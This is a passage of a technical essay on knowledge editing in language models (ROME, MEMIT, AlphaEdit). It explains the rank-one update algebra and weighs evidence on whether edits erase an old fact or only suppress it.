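# How Old and New Facts Compete Inside Edited Language Models

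## How a language model recalls a fact and how editing changes the answer

Knowledge editing is a set of methods for changing a trained language model's answer to a factual question by altering a small number of its weights, while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Researchers developed it because models contain mistakes and go out of date, and retraining a model to correct a single fact is too expensive. They usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, (s, r, o). An edit replaces the object o, which is the original answer, with a new answer, o*.

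Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, give an example from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. The edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes the prompt "The President of the United States is" with Trump. But if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model completes the same prompt with Biden. Xie, Cao and colleagues call this kind of edit superficial.

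The return of the original answer is hard to interpret because the added question contains Biden's name. The model might be copying the name from the prompt, or the old association might remain in the weights, with the edit merely outweighing it on the question without this addition. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some understanding of how a model produces an answer.

### The parts of a forward pass

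A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer then adds two further vectors to it. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write this as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $h^l$ is the vector at one token position after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention, and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer. The running total is the residual stream. No layer wipes anything from it. A late layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding something that points the other way, so the vector at the top is the token's starting vector plus everything that every layer added.

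Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head in a layer computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier token, takes an average of their vectors weighted by those strengths, and multiplies the result by its own matrix. The MLP processes each position separately. Its first matrix and a nonlinearity turn the incoming vector into a pattern of activations $k$, and its second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the output, $m = Wk$.

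*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that the two best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, both treat $W$ in that last formula as a linear associative memory. In this view, the pattern $k$ is a key representing something like "the Space Needle", and $Wk$ is the value the matrix returns for it, a vector that encodes properties of the Space Needle. The matrix stores many such pairs, but only approximately, because $W$ is the least-squares fit to all of them together.

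At the last position of the prompt, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The result of each comparison is that token's logit $z_t$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. What decides between the two answers is the difference

$$z_{o^*} - z_{o} = (u_{o^*} - u_{o}) \cdot h^{L}$$

where $L$ is the last layer. Because $h^L$ is a sum, this difference is a sum too, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the whole vector. Every head and MLP acting at that position pushes it up or down a little. So an edit can make o* win by adding a lot in its favour, and it can also do so by taking away whatever used to favour o.

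The logit lens applies the same comparison to a vector from the middle of the network, to see which tokens already score highly. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tried it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. For the subject "Iron Man", tokens such as Marvel, Ultron and Stark rank near the top at layer 40. They warn that the method is an approximation and works worst in early layers. A low logit-lens score for the original answer is therefore weak evidence that information about it is gone.

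### From the subject to the answer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where in the model a fact sits. The method runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every intermediate vector. In the second, the experimenter adds noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which spoils the prediction. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

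Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues tested the components separately, MLP outputs at that token had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

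Showing that information passes through part of a model does not show that the part stores it. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Peter Hase and others that one can change a fact by editing weights other than those that localisation methods identify.

The usual account of how a language model recalls a fact comes from Geva and colleagues. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (six billion parameters, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 questions it already answered correctly. They blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the answers depended on. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple.

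In the early and middle layers, MLPs add information associated with the subject to the representation of its last token ("Music"). In higher layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens that the logit lens finds at this position are words connected with the subject in Wikipedia. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt. Then, in the middle-to-upper layers, attention heads at that position extract the requested attribute from the subject representation. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in those layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

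A lot of selection happens in that last step. The eventual answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject position, but it ranked first in the attention output.

The remaining layers determine the output. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, traced the prompt "The official language of France is" through a GPT-2 model. "French" became the top token at the last position after the MLP of layer 17, and several later attention heads raised its probability further. The answer had been climbing gradually through the early and middle layers, which fits less well with the idea that the model extracts it at a single late point.

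Some results in Geva and colleagues' study complicate editing a fact in one place. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL questions, attention extracted the answer by ranking it first in at least one layer, so many facts reach the output by some other or more diffuse route. In 30.2% of these extractions (39.3% in GPT-J), the matrix of some attention head already mapped the subject to the answer. An edit confined to MLP weights leaves such heads unchanged.

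The models are also old, from 2019 and 2021. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, factual associations are located more in attention than in the MLPs. For current models, the sequence above is a starting hypothesis that researchers need to check for each family.

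### What each editing method changes

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) builds on the causal tracing work and changes only the MLP output matrix of one middle layer. It first computes a key for the subject by averaging the MLP's activations at the last subject token over short random texts that end with the subject's name. Gradient descent then searches for a value, a vector that makes the model predict the new answer o* when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were. A rank-one change to the matrix then makes the key return the new value. Meng and colleagues tried the edit at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, and it generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18. The search for the value rewards the prediction of o* but has no term for whatever else in the network supports the original answer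 o.

MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Meng and colleagues edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses layers 5 to 10 for a LLaMA model. The method first computes a target vector for the last subject token at the top of this range. Then, starting from the lowest layer, it updates each MLP to close a roughly equal share of the gap between the current vector and the target, recomputing the activations after each change. ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best least-squares compromise between the new pairs and the ones already there.

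Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, take MEMIT's update and filter it. They estimate the keys of other knowledge, $K_0$, from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute a projection $P$ that strips from the weight change $\Delta$ everything that would act on those keys:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In practice, AlphaEdit treats directions with very small eigenvalues as if these were zero, so the equality is approximate. After 2,000 sequential edits on LLaMA3-8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.65% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same figure for AlphaEdit, 99.25%. They also found that performance degraded after around 5,000 edits and that the method's advantage was inconsistent across newer model families. The filter is meant to protect other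 facts and has no specific effect on the original answer for the edited fact.

Fine-tuning is a simpler alternative that uses ordinary gradient descent to train the model on the prompt with its new answer. In their comparisons, Meng and colleagues fine-tune one layer, and a variant called FT+L also limits how much each weight can change.

Yao and colleagues examined how models processed an edited fact, whose new answer was "Intel", after editing with ROME and after fine-tuning layer 0. With ROME, the new information appeared at the subject position, and an attention head that used to carry the word "controller" to the last position now carried "Intel". With fine-tuning, the layer 0 MLP alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10 and dominated the computation that followed. Both edits also affected an unrelated question about who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues tentatively suggest that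 edits "may not alter the storage but merely add signals". They base this interpretation on a handful of cases, but it can be tested in other experiments.

### What the scores measure

Much of the research on editing uses CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built alongside ROME. Each record asks for a false fact, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, when he was a physicist. False facts make a harder test than true ones because the model starts out giving them a low probability. A record also has two rewordings of the statement, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original object is correct, and three prompts for generating longer text. Three scores come from comparing probabilities after the edit:

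| Score | Prompts | The edit passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edited statement | P(o*) > P(o) |
| Generalisation | Rewordings of it | P(o*) > P(o) |
| Locality, or specificity | The same relation for neighbouring subjects | P(o) > P(o*) |

These measures catch bad edits. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalisation and 75.4% on locality, compared with 78.1% locality for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning also scored 100% on efficacy, but only 40.4% on locality, because the model gave the new answer for other subjects too. FT+L generalised too little, with its edits carrying over to only 48.7% of the rewordings.

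Unedited GPT-2 XL already passes the efficacy test in 22.2% of cases, because CounterFact uses the true object as o whether or not the model originally predicted it. The model had no firm original answer in those cases, so they are of little use for studying how an original answer returns after editing. Xie and colleagues avoid this by keeping only facts that the unedited model got right.

Efficacy also can't show whether an edit suppressed the old association or erased it. In suppression, the original answer scores lower than the new one at the output, but the information that produces it remains in the weights. In erasure, that information is gone, so no ordinary prompt or small intervention recovers it. The following invented logits show how both can get the same efficacy score. Suppose that before the edit, o has a logit of 12 and o* has a logit of 4.

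| Edited model | Prompt | Logit of o | Logit of o* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Plain question | 12 | 4 + 11 = 15 | New |
| Erasure | Plain question | 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 | New |
| Suppression | Edit's contribution halved | 12 | 4 + 5.5 = 9.5 | Original |
| Erasure | Edit's contribution halved | 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | New |

On the plain question, both models favour the new answer by three logits, or odds of about 20 to 1, so both pass. The difference between them appears only when a change in the prompt weakens the edit's contribution. The first model then returns to its old answer, but the second does not. Generalisation scores reveal this difference only if a rewording happens to weaken the edit's contribution, and the rewordings keep the subject's name, which is what the edited key responds to. Locality scores don't reveal it because they test other subjects.

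Xie and colleagues found that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all reached 100% efficacy on their LLaMA3 test set. Yet when a Wikipedia summary of the original answer preceded the prompt, models edited with each method gave that answer in more than half of the cases. The test cases had been selected because they were prone to this. As with the Biden question, the added text names the old answer, so this result alone cannot show whether the model is using leftover knowledge or copying from the text.

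Erasure is also a claim about every ordinary prompt, so no finite list of prompts can establish it. But if the model reliably gave the old answer to even one prompt that doesn't mention it, that would count heavily against erasure. Settling the question requires examining the weights and the computation. The first thing to examine is what happens to the old association when the model gives the new answer, since efficacy doesn't measure this.

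## What a rank-one edit does to the old association

ROME changes a single matrix by an explicit formula, so we can calculate the edited layer's output for a given prompt and how much of the old value it still contains. The rest of the network also affects which answer the model gives, but the formula gives one reason why the original answer might return when the prompt changes.

### The ROME update

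Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys that the MLP output matrix $W$ already stores, and the columns of $V$ their values. To insert a new pair, Meng and colleagues look for a new matrix $W'$ that solves

$$\min_{W'} \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*$$

where $k^*$ is the key for the edited subject and $v^*$ is the new value. The minimisation keeps the other pairs close to what they were, and the constraint forces the matrix to return $v^*$ for $k^*$. The solution is

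$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^\top$ measures how large the stored keys' components are in each direction. $Wk^*$ is the old value, so the numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so the constraint holds exactly.

Because $W$ is the least-squares fit to the stored pairs, $WC = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint, with $\Lambda$ as its Lagrange multiplier, gives $W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k^{*\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. The keys a model stored in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text, using every kind of token, not only subject names.

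The change is a column vector times a row vector. The row, $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$, determines how strongly the edit responds to an incoming key, and the column determines what the edit adds to the output. Any key at right angles to $C^{-1}k^*$ produces exactly the same output as before the edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, where a key has 14,336 entries, these keys form a 14,335-dimensional space. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the column-times-row form to identify edited layers. The form also makes edits well suited to singular-value analysis, which splits a matrix into products of this kind.

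### How much of the old value remains

Multiplying the edited matrix by any key $k$ gives

$$W'k = Wk + a(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad a(k) = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The key-match coefficient $a(k)$ equals 1 for the edited key itself, so the layer outputs $v^*$, which fully replaces the old value. When $a(k) = 0$, the edit adds nothing to the layer's output. The coefficient can also be negative or greater than 1.

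To see how the old value comes back, split the key into $k = a(k)k^* + e$, where $e$ is the part to which the edit does not respond. The unedited matrix returns $a(k)Wk^* + We$ and the edited one returns $a(k)v^* + We$. The edit has swapped the old value for the new one in the first term and left $We$ alone. Now take a prompt for which the unedited matrix still returned the old value in full, so that $Wk = Wk^*$. In that case

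$$W'k = (1 - a(k))\,Wk^* + a(k)\,v^*$$

At $a(k) = 0.7$, the layer writes 70% of the new value and 30% of the old one.

A key can retrieve all of the old value but match the edit only partly because of $C^{-1}$. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, explain that $C^{-1}$ shrinks directions that many stored keys share and amplifies rarely used ones, which steers the edit away from other facts. Suppose there are only two directions, and $C$ has the value 100 for the common one and 1 for the rare one. The edited key is $(10, 1)$, and the key from another prompt is $(10, 0)$. The two keys are almost identical by the usual measure, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, but $a(k)$ is only 0.5. If the old value depends mainly on the common direction, the second key retrieves nearly all of it but only half of the edit.

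### Which prompts weaken the match

The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, and these models process text from left to right, so words after the subject cannot affect the key. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle stands in the city of" have the same key and the same $a(k)$. Only the text before the subject, or a different name for the subject, can weaken the match.

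To allow for this, ROME averages the key over 20 short random prefixes. Since $a(k)$ is linear in $k$, its average over those prefixes is exactly 1, though its value for a single prefix may be higher or lower. Without the prefixes, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME's published code did not exactly follow the published equation. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that the code mixed the averaged key with a key from a single prompt. If the two overlap poorly, the denominator of $\Lambda$ can become very small and the update enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that this mismatch explained cases where a single edit wrecked a model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In those cases, the worst perplexity was between about 10,600 and 26,100 with the original code, and between 33 and 71 once the code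 used one key throughout. The version of ROME used in an experiment therefore matters, because a model broken in this way may stop giving the new answer for reasons unrelated to the old association.

For rewordings in the same language, the evidence on key matching is indirect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the subject's key in original and reworded prompts for 500 facts in GPT-J. Average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers also carried over less well to rewordings. In one set of 240 facts, the model answered a reworded question correctly 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5, but only 31.7% after an edit at layer 20. Efficacy on CounterFact, measured with the exact edited statement, fell only from 100% to 94%. A weakening key match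 would produce this pattern. But cosine similarity leaves out $C$, and an edit at layer 20 has fewer layers after it to act on what it writes, so the key is probably not the whole explanation.

Verma and colleagues computed $a(k)$, which they call the "key-space propagation scalar", for a harder change of prompt. They edited facts in English at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, then calculated $a(k)$ using the same subject's key in another language. The average was 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. By the formula above, the edit hardly changes the layer's output for Hindi and Urdu.

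They then trained the model to give translations of a subject more similar keys, which raised the coefficients to between 0.52 and 0.86. After this training, the new answer was more probable than the original in 59.2% of Urdu cases, up from 46.7%, but in 61.2% of German cases, down from 72.6%. More similar keys therefore didn't reliably produce better edits. One reason is that an edit made directly in the other language would have written a vector pointing mostly in a different direction from the English one. The edits were also weak even in English, where ROME made the new answer more probable than the original in only 50.8% of CounterFact cases. The measured coefficients are more informative here than the success rates.

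The match can also be high when an editor wants it to be low. The key depends on the subject and not on the relation, so questions about a person's team and citizenship produce nearly the same key. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J and found that the cosine similarity of the keys approached 1 when both edits concerned the same subject. In those cases, the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. For ROME, it follows from the algebra that when $a(k)$ is close to 1, a second edit replaces the value that the first edit wrote, just as the first replaced the model's original value.

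Smaller overlaps between different subjects can add up. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-J, each on a different subject. The model still gradually forgot earlier edits as the edited layer moved away from its original weights.

### What the search for the new value rewards

"Fully replaced" describes the vector that the layer writes. How much support for the original answer remains at $a(k) = 1$ depends on what $v^*$ contains, and so on what ROME's search for it rewards. Leaving aside a small weight-decay term, the search looks for the vector $z$ that minimises

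$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $x_j$ is one of $N$ random prefixes, $p'$ is "[subject] is a", $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ as the edited layer's MLP output at the last subject token, and $P$ is the unedited model's prediction. The first term falls as the new answer becomes more probable, and the second is the penalty on changed continuations of $p'$.

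Gradients for this objective flow back through every layer after the edited one. The search can therefore raise the probability of o* with a vector that directly encodes o*, one that changes what later attention heads extract, or one that triggers later MLPs.

Minimizing the objective tends to lower the original answer's probability, because probabilities sum to one, but it does not require erasing the old association. The derivative of $-\log P(o^*)$ with respect to the logit of o is the current probability of o, so gradient descent pushes that logit down less as o becomes less probable. Meng and colleagues stop the search after 20 steps, or earlier if the loss reaches 0.05. Ignoring the penalty, if o and o* were the only possible answers, a three-logit lead for o* would give a loss of 0.049 and end the search. The loss would be the same whether the lead came from raising the logit of o*,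 lowering the logit of o, or both.

He et al. found that after editing, the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the original knowledge. The figure is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it, because an old answer can rank that high just because it is a plausible answer of the right type.

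### How MEMIT divides the change

For a batch of edits, the least-squares compromise that Meng and colleagues use in MEMIT changes a layer's matrix by

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the edited subjects, and the columns of $R$ are the changes needed in the layer's output for those keys. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ protects existing key-value pairs more strongly, and a typical value is 15,000.

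With only one edit in the batch, the match at the edited key works out as

$$a(k^*) = \frac{q}{1 + q}, \qquad q = k^{*\top}C_0^{-1}k^*$$

which is always below 1. A MEMIT layer never delivers quite all of its intended change, even for the key on which the edit was made, and raising $\lambda$ makes the shortfall larger.

Spreading the edit over several layers compensates for this. MEMIT's target vector is $z = h^L + \delta$, where $h^L$ is now the last subject token's vector at the last edited layer and $\delta$ is the change that gradient descent finds. Layer $l$'s share is $1/(L - l + 1)$ of the remaining gap to $z$. For the six layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, these fractions are 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If each layer delivered its full share, each would contribute a sixth of $\delta$. If each delivered only 80% of its share, and these additions reached the last edited layer unchanged,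 about 5% of the gap would remain, compared with 20% if a single layer had made the whole edit.

The target is the old vector plus a correction $\delta$, so whatever in the old vector supported the original answer is still there unless $\delta$ happens to cancel it. The length of $\delta$ is also usually limited. For MEMIT, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* limits it to 0.75 times the length of the old vector in GPT-J and 0.9 times in a LLaMA model.

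In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) added one layer's share at a time to that layer's MLP output and measured the rise in the probability of o*, using 200 CounterFact facts and three models. The last edited layer's share raised the probability by nearly 1.0, and the first layer's by less than 0.1. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, which gave the last layer the whole of $\delta$ and the first layer only a fifth or a sixth. In an actual MEMIT edit, the last layer supplies only what the earlier ones have left. Still, the result shows that a small share of the correction can have almost no visible effect until other layers add theirs. A prompt that weakens the match in several layers at once could therefore undo an edit that would survive a weak match in one.

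When facts are edited in a batch, a key that matches its own edit imperfectly also picks up parts of other facts' edits. Using MEMIT batches of 50, Verma and colleagues compared the combined size of these cross-matches with the combined size of the matches between facts and their own edits. The ratio was between 4 and 5 for German prompts and between 8 and 20 for Hindi and Urdu. There are 49 cross-matches for every proper match, so a ratio of 7 means a typical cross-match is as large as a proper one. For Hindi and Urdu, the more distant languages, the layer therefore mostly wrote a mixture of unrelated edits.

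### A worked example

This invented example compares the two answers in logits, assuming that every contribution passes to the output unchanged. Before the edit, the old answer o gets 6 logits from the old value at the edited layer and 3 from other layers. The new answer o* starts at 0, and the new value gives it 12. If a prompt has match $a$ and the unedited matrix would still return the old value in full, then after the edit o scores $3 + 6(1 - a)$ and o* scores $12a$, so they tie at $a = 0.5$.

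Changing what the new value does moves the tie:

| What the new value does at $a = 1$ | Score of o | Score of o* | Tie at $a$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives o* 12 | $3 + 6(1-a)$ | $12a$ | 0.5 |
| Gives o* 24 | $3 + 6(1-a)$ | $24a$ | 0.3 |
| Gives o* 12 and takes 6 from o | $3 + 6(1-a) - 6a$ | $12a$ | 0.375 |
| Gives o* 12 and still gives o the old 6 | $9$ | $12a$ | 0.75 |

All four edits pass the efficacy test when the match is perfect. In the last row, the new answer leads by only three logits, about where ROME's search could stop, and that edit fails first as the match weakens. Promoting the new answer harder and suppressing the old one both make an edit more robust, so we can't tell from robustness alone which of the two happened.

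The original answer can also return even when the match is complete. Suppose a context gives o another 10 logits, with the edit in the first row at $a = 1$. The old answer now wins by 13 logits to 12, even though the edited layer writes none of the old value. In the same context, the new answer would still win by 24 to 13 with the edit in the second row, and by 12 to 7 with the edit in the third.

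The added question about Joe Biden could work by naming him or by putting text before "the United States", which may change the key. Computing $a(k)$ for the prompt with and without the question would show whether the match had fallen far enough to matter.

### What the algebra leaves out

The formula for $W'k$ is exact for the edited matrix, but the worked example wrongly treats the rest of the network as a fixed sum. Each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. If an edit adds a very long vector at the subject token, normalisation shrinks everything else there, including any support for the original answer that other layers added. The 3 logits from other layers could then fall without any change to the weights that produce them. The rescaling just before the output matters less because it mostly changes the margin between the answers, not which one scores higher.

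The example also assumes that attention reads the subject token with a fixed strength, which an edited vector can change. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that after MEMIT edits, the edited MLPs contributed only slightly more to the answer than before, while attention in later layers contributed far more. In a model edited at layers 4 to 8, attention's contribution jumped at layers 17 to 22. The 12 logits credited to the new value may therefore depend on attention heads well above the edit, and a prompt could weaken those heads' contribution without changing the key.

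Later MLPs are nonlinear too, so half of the new value won't necessarily produce half of its logits. An answer could switch suddenly at some value of $a(k)$, or barely change over a wide range of values. Verma and colleagues use a linear approximation to connect the edited layer to the output. They found that errors at that layer correlated only weakly with the loss in editing performance across languages, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22.

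## Rival accounts of how the new answer wins

ROME and MEMIT change the vector the model computes at the last subject token. Unless the prompt ends there, an edit can affect the answer only through later attention heads and MLPs, whose weights are mostly unchanged. There are three main accounts of what those components do with the edited vector and whether the old association is still active elsewhere.

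### Replacement, stronger signal and downstream suppression

ROME is meant to replace the old answer with the new one. Meng and colleagues describe it as a way "to directly write in a new key-value pair". The edited layer writes a new value for the subject instead of the old one, and the later layers are unchanged. An attention head that extracted "Seattle" from the representation of the Space Needle now performs the same operation on a different vector and gets a different city. This works as long as no other component supplies the old answer.

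The idea that an edit merely outweighs the old fact appears in a comment by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, under the post *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). The post studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, proposed retraining the relevant MLPs with one athlete's sport changed, then checking which weights had moved. Nanda replied that this resembled ROME, which he described as inserting "louder facts that drown out the old ones" and perhaps also suppressing the old ones. He added that optimising a model's behaviour can't distinguish a true edit from a new fact in another layer that cancels the old one.

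Other findings make Nanda's remark plausible, though it is not itself experimental evidence. Nanda and colleagues located the lookup of an athlete's sport in MLPs 2 to 6 but could not narrow it down to a single layer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that models recall facts by adding up several independent contributions, which reinforce each other on the correct answer. Changing one could therefore leave the others in place.

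However, even if several MLP layers support the old answer before an edit, the unedited ones may not still support it afterward. In Pythia, the MLPs that look up the sport depend on each other's outputs. If an edit changes layer 4, layers 5 and 6 receive a different input and may stop supporting the old sport, even though their weights haven't changed.

The third account, downstream suppression, tries to explain how changing one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, can override a fact that the model can retrieve by several routes. *One Mask to Rule Them All* proposes that the edited MLP writes an amplified signal, which attention in later layers responds to unusually strongly. This overattention stops the model from retrieving the original answer, but the information behind that answer stays in the weights.

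Reading the new signal strongly doesn't by itself explain why the original answer gets weaker. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to the subject token attends less to the others, which would reduce the old information it reads from them. But if the old information is in the same vector as the new value, a head that reads this vector more strongly reads more of both. The original answer would then have to weaken some other way. If the new value has a large norm, normalisation could shrink the original answer, or later components could counteract it.

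*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) provides more direct support for the idea that later components suppress the original answer. It compares successful and failed edits by attributing the output to individual neurons. Across several editing methods, attention in the middle and late layers mostly promoted the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the original one. Attribution shows which components' contributions change when an edit succeeds, but not what would happen if those components were removed.

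The original answer's probability falls under all three accounts, so its logit is more informative. If the new answer wins only by being stronger, the original answer's logit should stay close to its old value. Replacement lowers it because later heads read a changed vector in the usual way, whereas downstream suppression lowers it because those heads change how strongly they read or other components start subtracting from it. An experimenter could test the role of attention strengths by running the edited model with the strengths saved from the unedited model. If the original answer's logit stayed low, changed attention strengths could not be keeping it down.

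The accounts are also compatible. A single edit might replace the old value in one layer, outweigh what remains of it in another, and reduce how much late attention heads retrieve.

### Editing away from where the fact appears to be

If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the correct answer's probability came back when they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers. They then applied ROME at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. Their measure of success was the rewrite score,

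$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

which is 1 when the edit raises the probability of the new answer as far as possible.

Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to these facts still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

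Tracing had little variation to explain, though. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. The drop at layer 28 probably accounts for much of the variation that the choice of layer explains.

Harder versions of the task partly answer this worry. Hase and colleagues tried four of them:

- Tracing reversal trains the model to give the answer it produced when the subject was noisy.
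- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the correct answer without naming a new one.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the correct answer.
- Fact forcing trains the model to give the correct answer even when the subject is noisy, which makes the task as similar as possible to causal tracing.

They ran each version with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variation. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship was for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing still added only about 3 points. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with another localisation method.

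The erasure result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the replacement account. If a particular layer held the fact, knowing which layer should help remove it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers over five or ten others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because later layers depend heavily on correct input from earlier ones.

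None of this proves that the original answer survives and gets suppressed. Causal tracing doesn't show where the weights store a fact. Suppose a fact's strongest tracing effect is at layers 16 to 20, and those layers use a subject representation that layer 6 helped build. An edit at layer 6 changes their input, so they may never produce the old answer. The edit would then have replaced the old answer at an earlier layer than the traced ones.

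The opposite order is harder to reconcile with replacement. If the effect peaks at layers 1 to 3 and the edit is at layer 17, the old information is already in the residual stream before the edited MLP acts, and attention heads may already have read it. The new value then has to outweigh the old information, cancel it or change how later layers use it. Hase and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these options, because the rewrite score depends only on the probability of the new answer.

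Wang and Veitch (2025) conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. They adapted methods for aligning language models to search for the best possible intervention at a given location. In their example, interventions at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. ROME's success at a middle layer therefore doesn't confirm replacement, nor can we tell where the original answer is from edits that succeed elsewhere.

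### Self-repair and suppression in unedited models

Both alternatives to replacement require later layers to do more than pass along what they receive. Unedited models have such layers, but the known examples support the two accounts less than they first appear to.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. They used a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large, since the damage can also spread to later layers.

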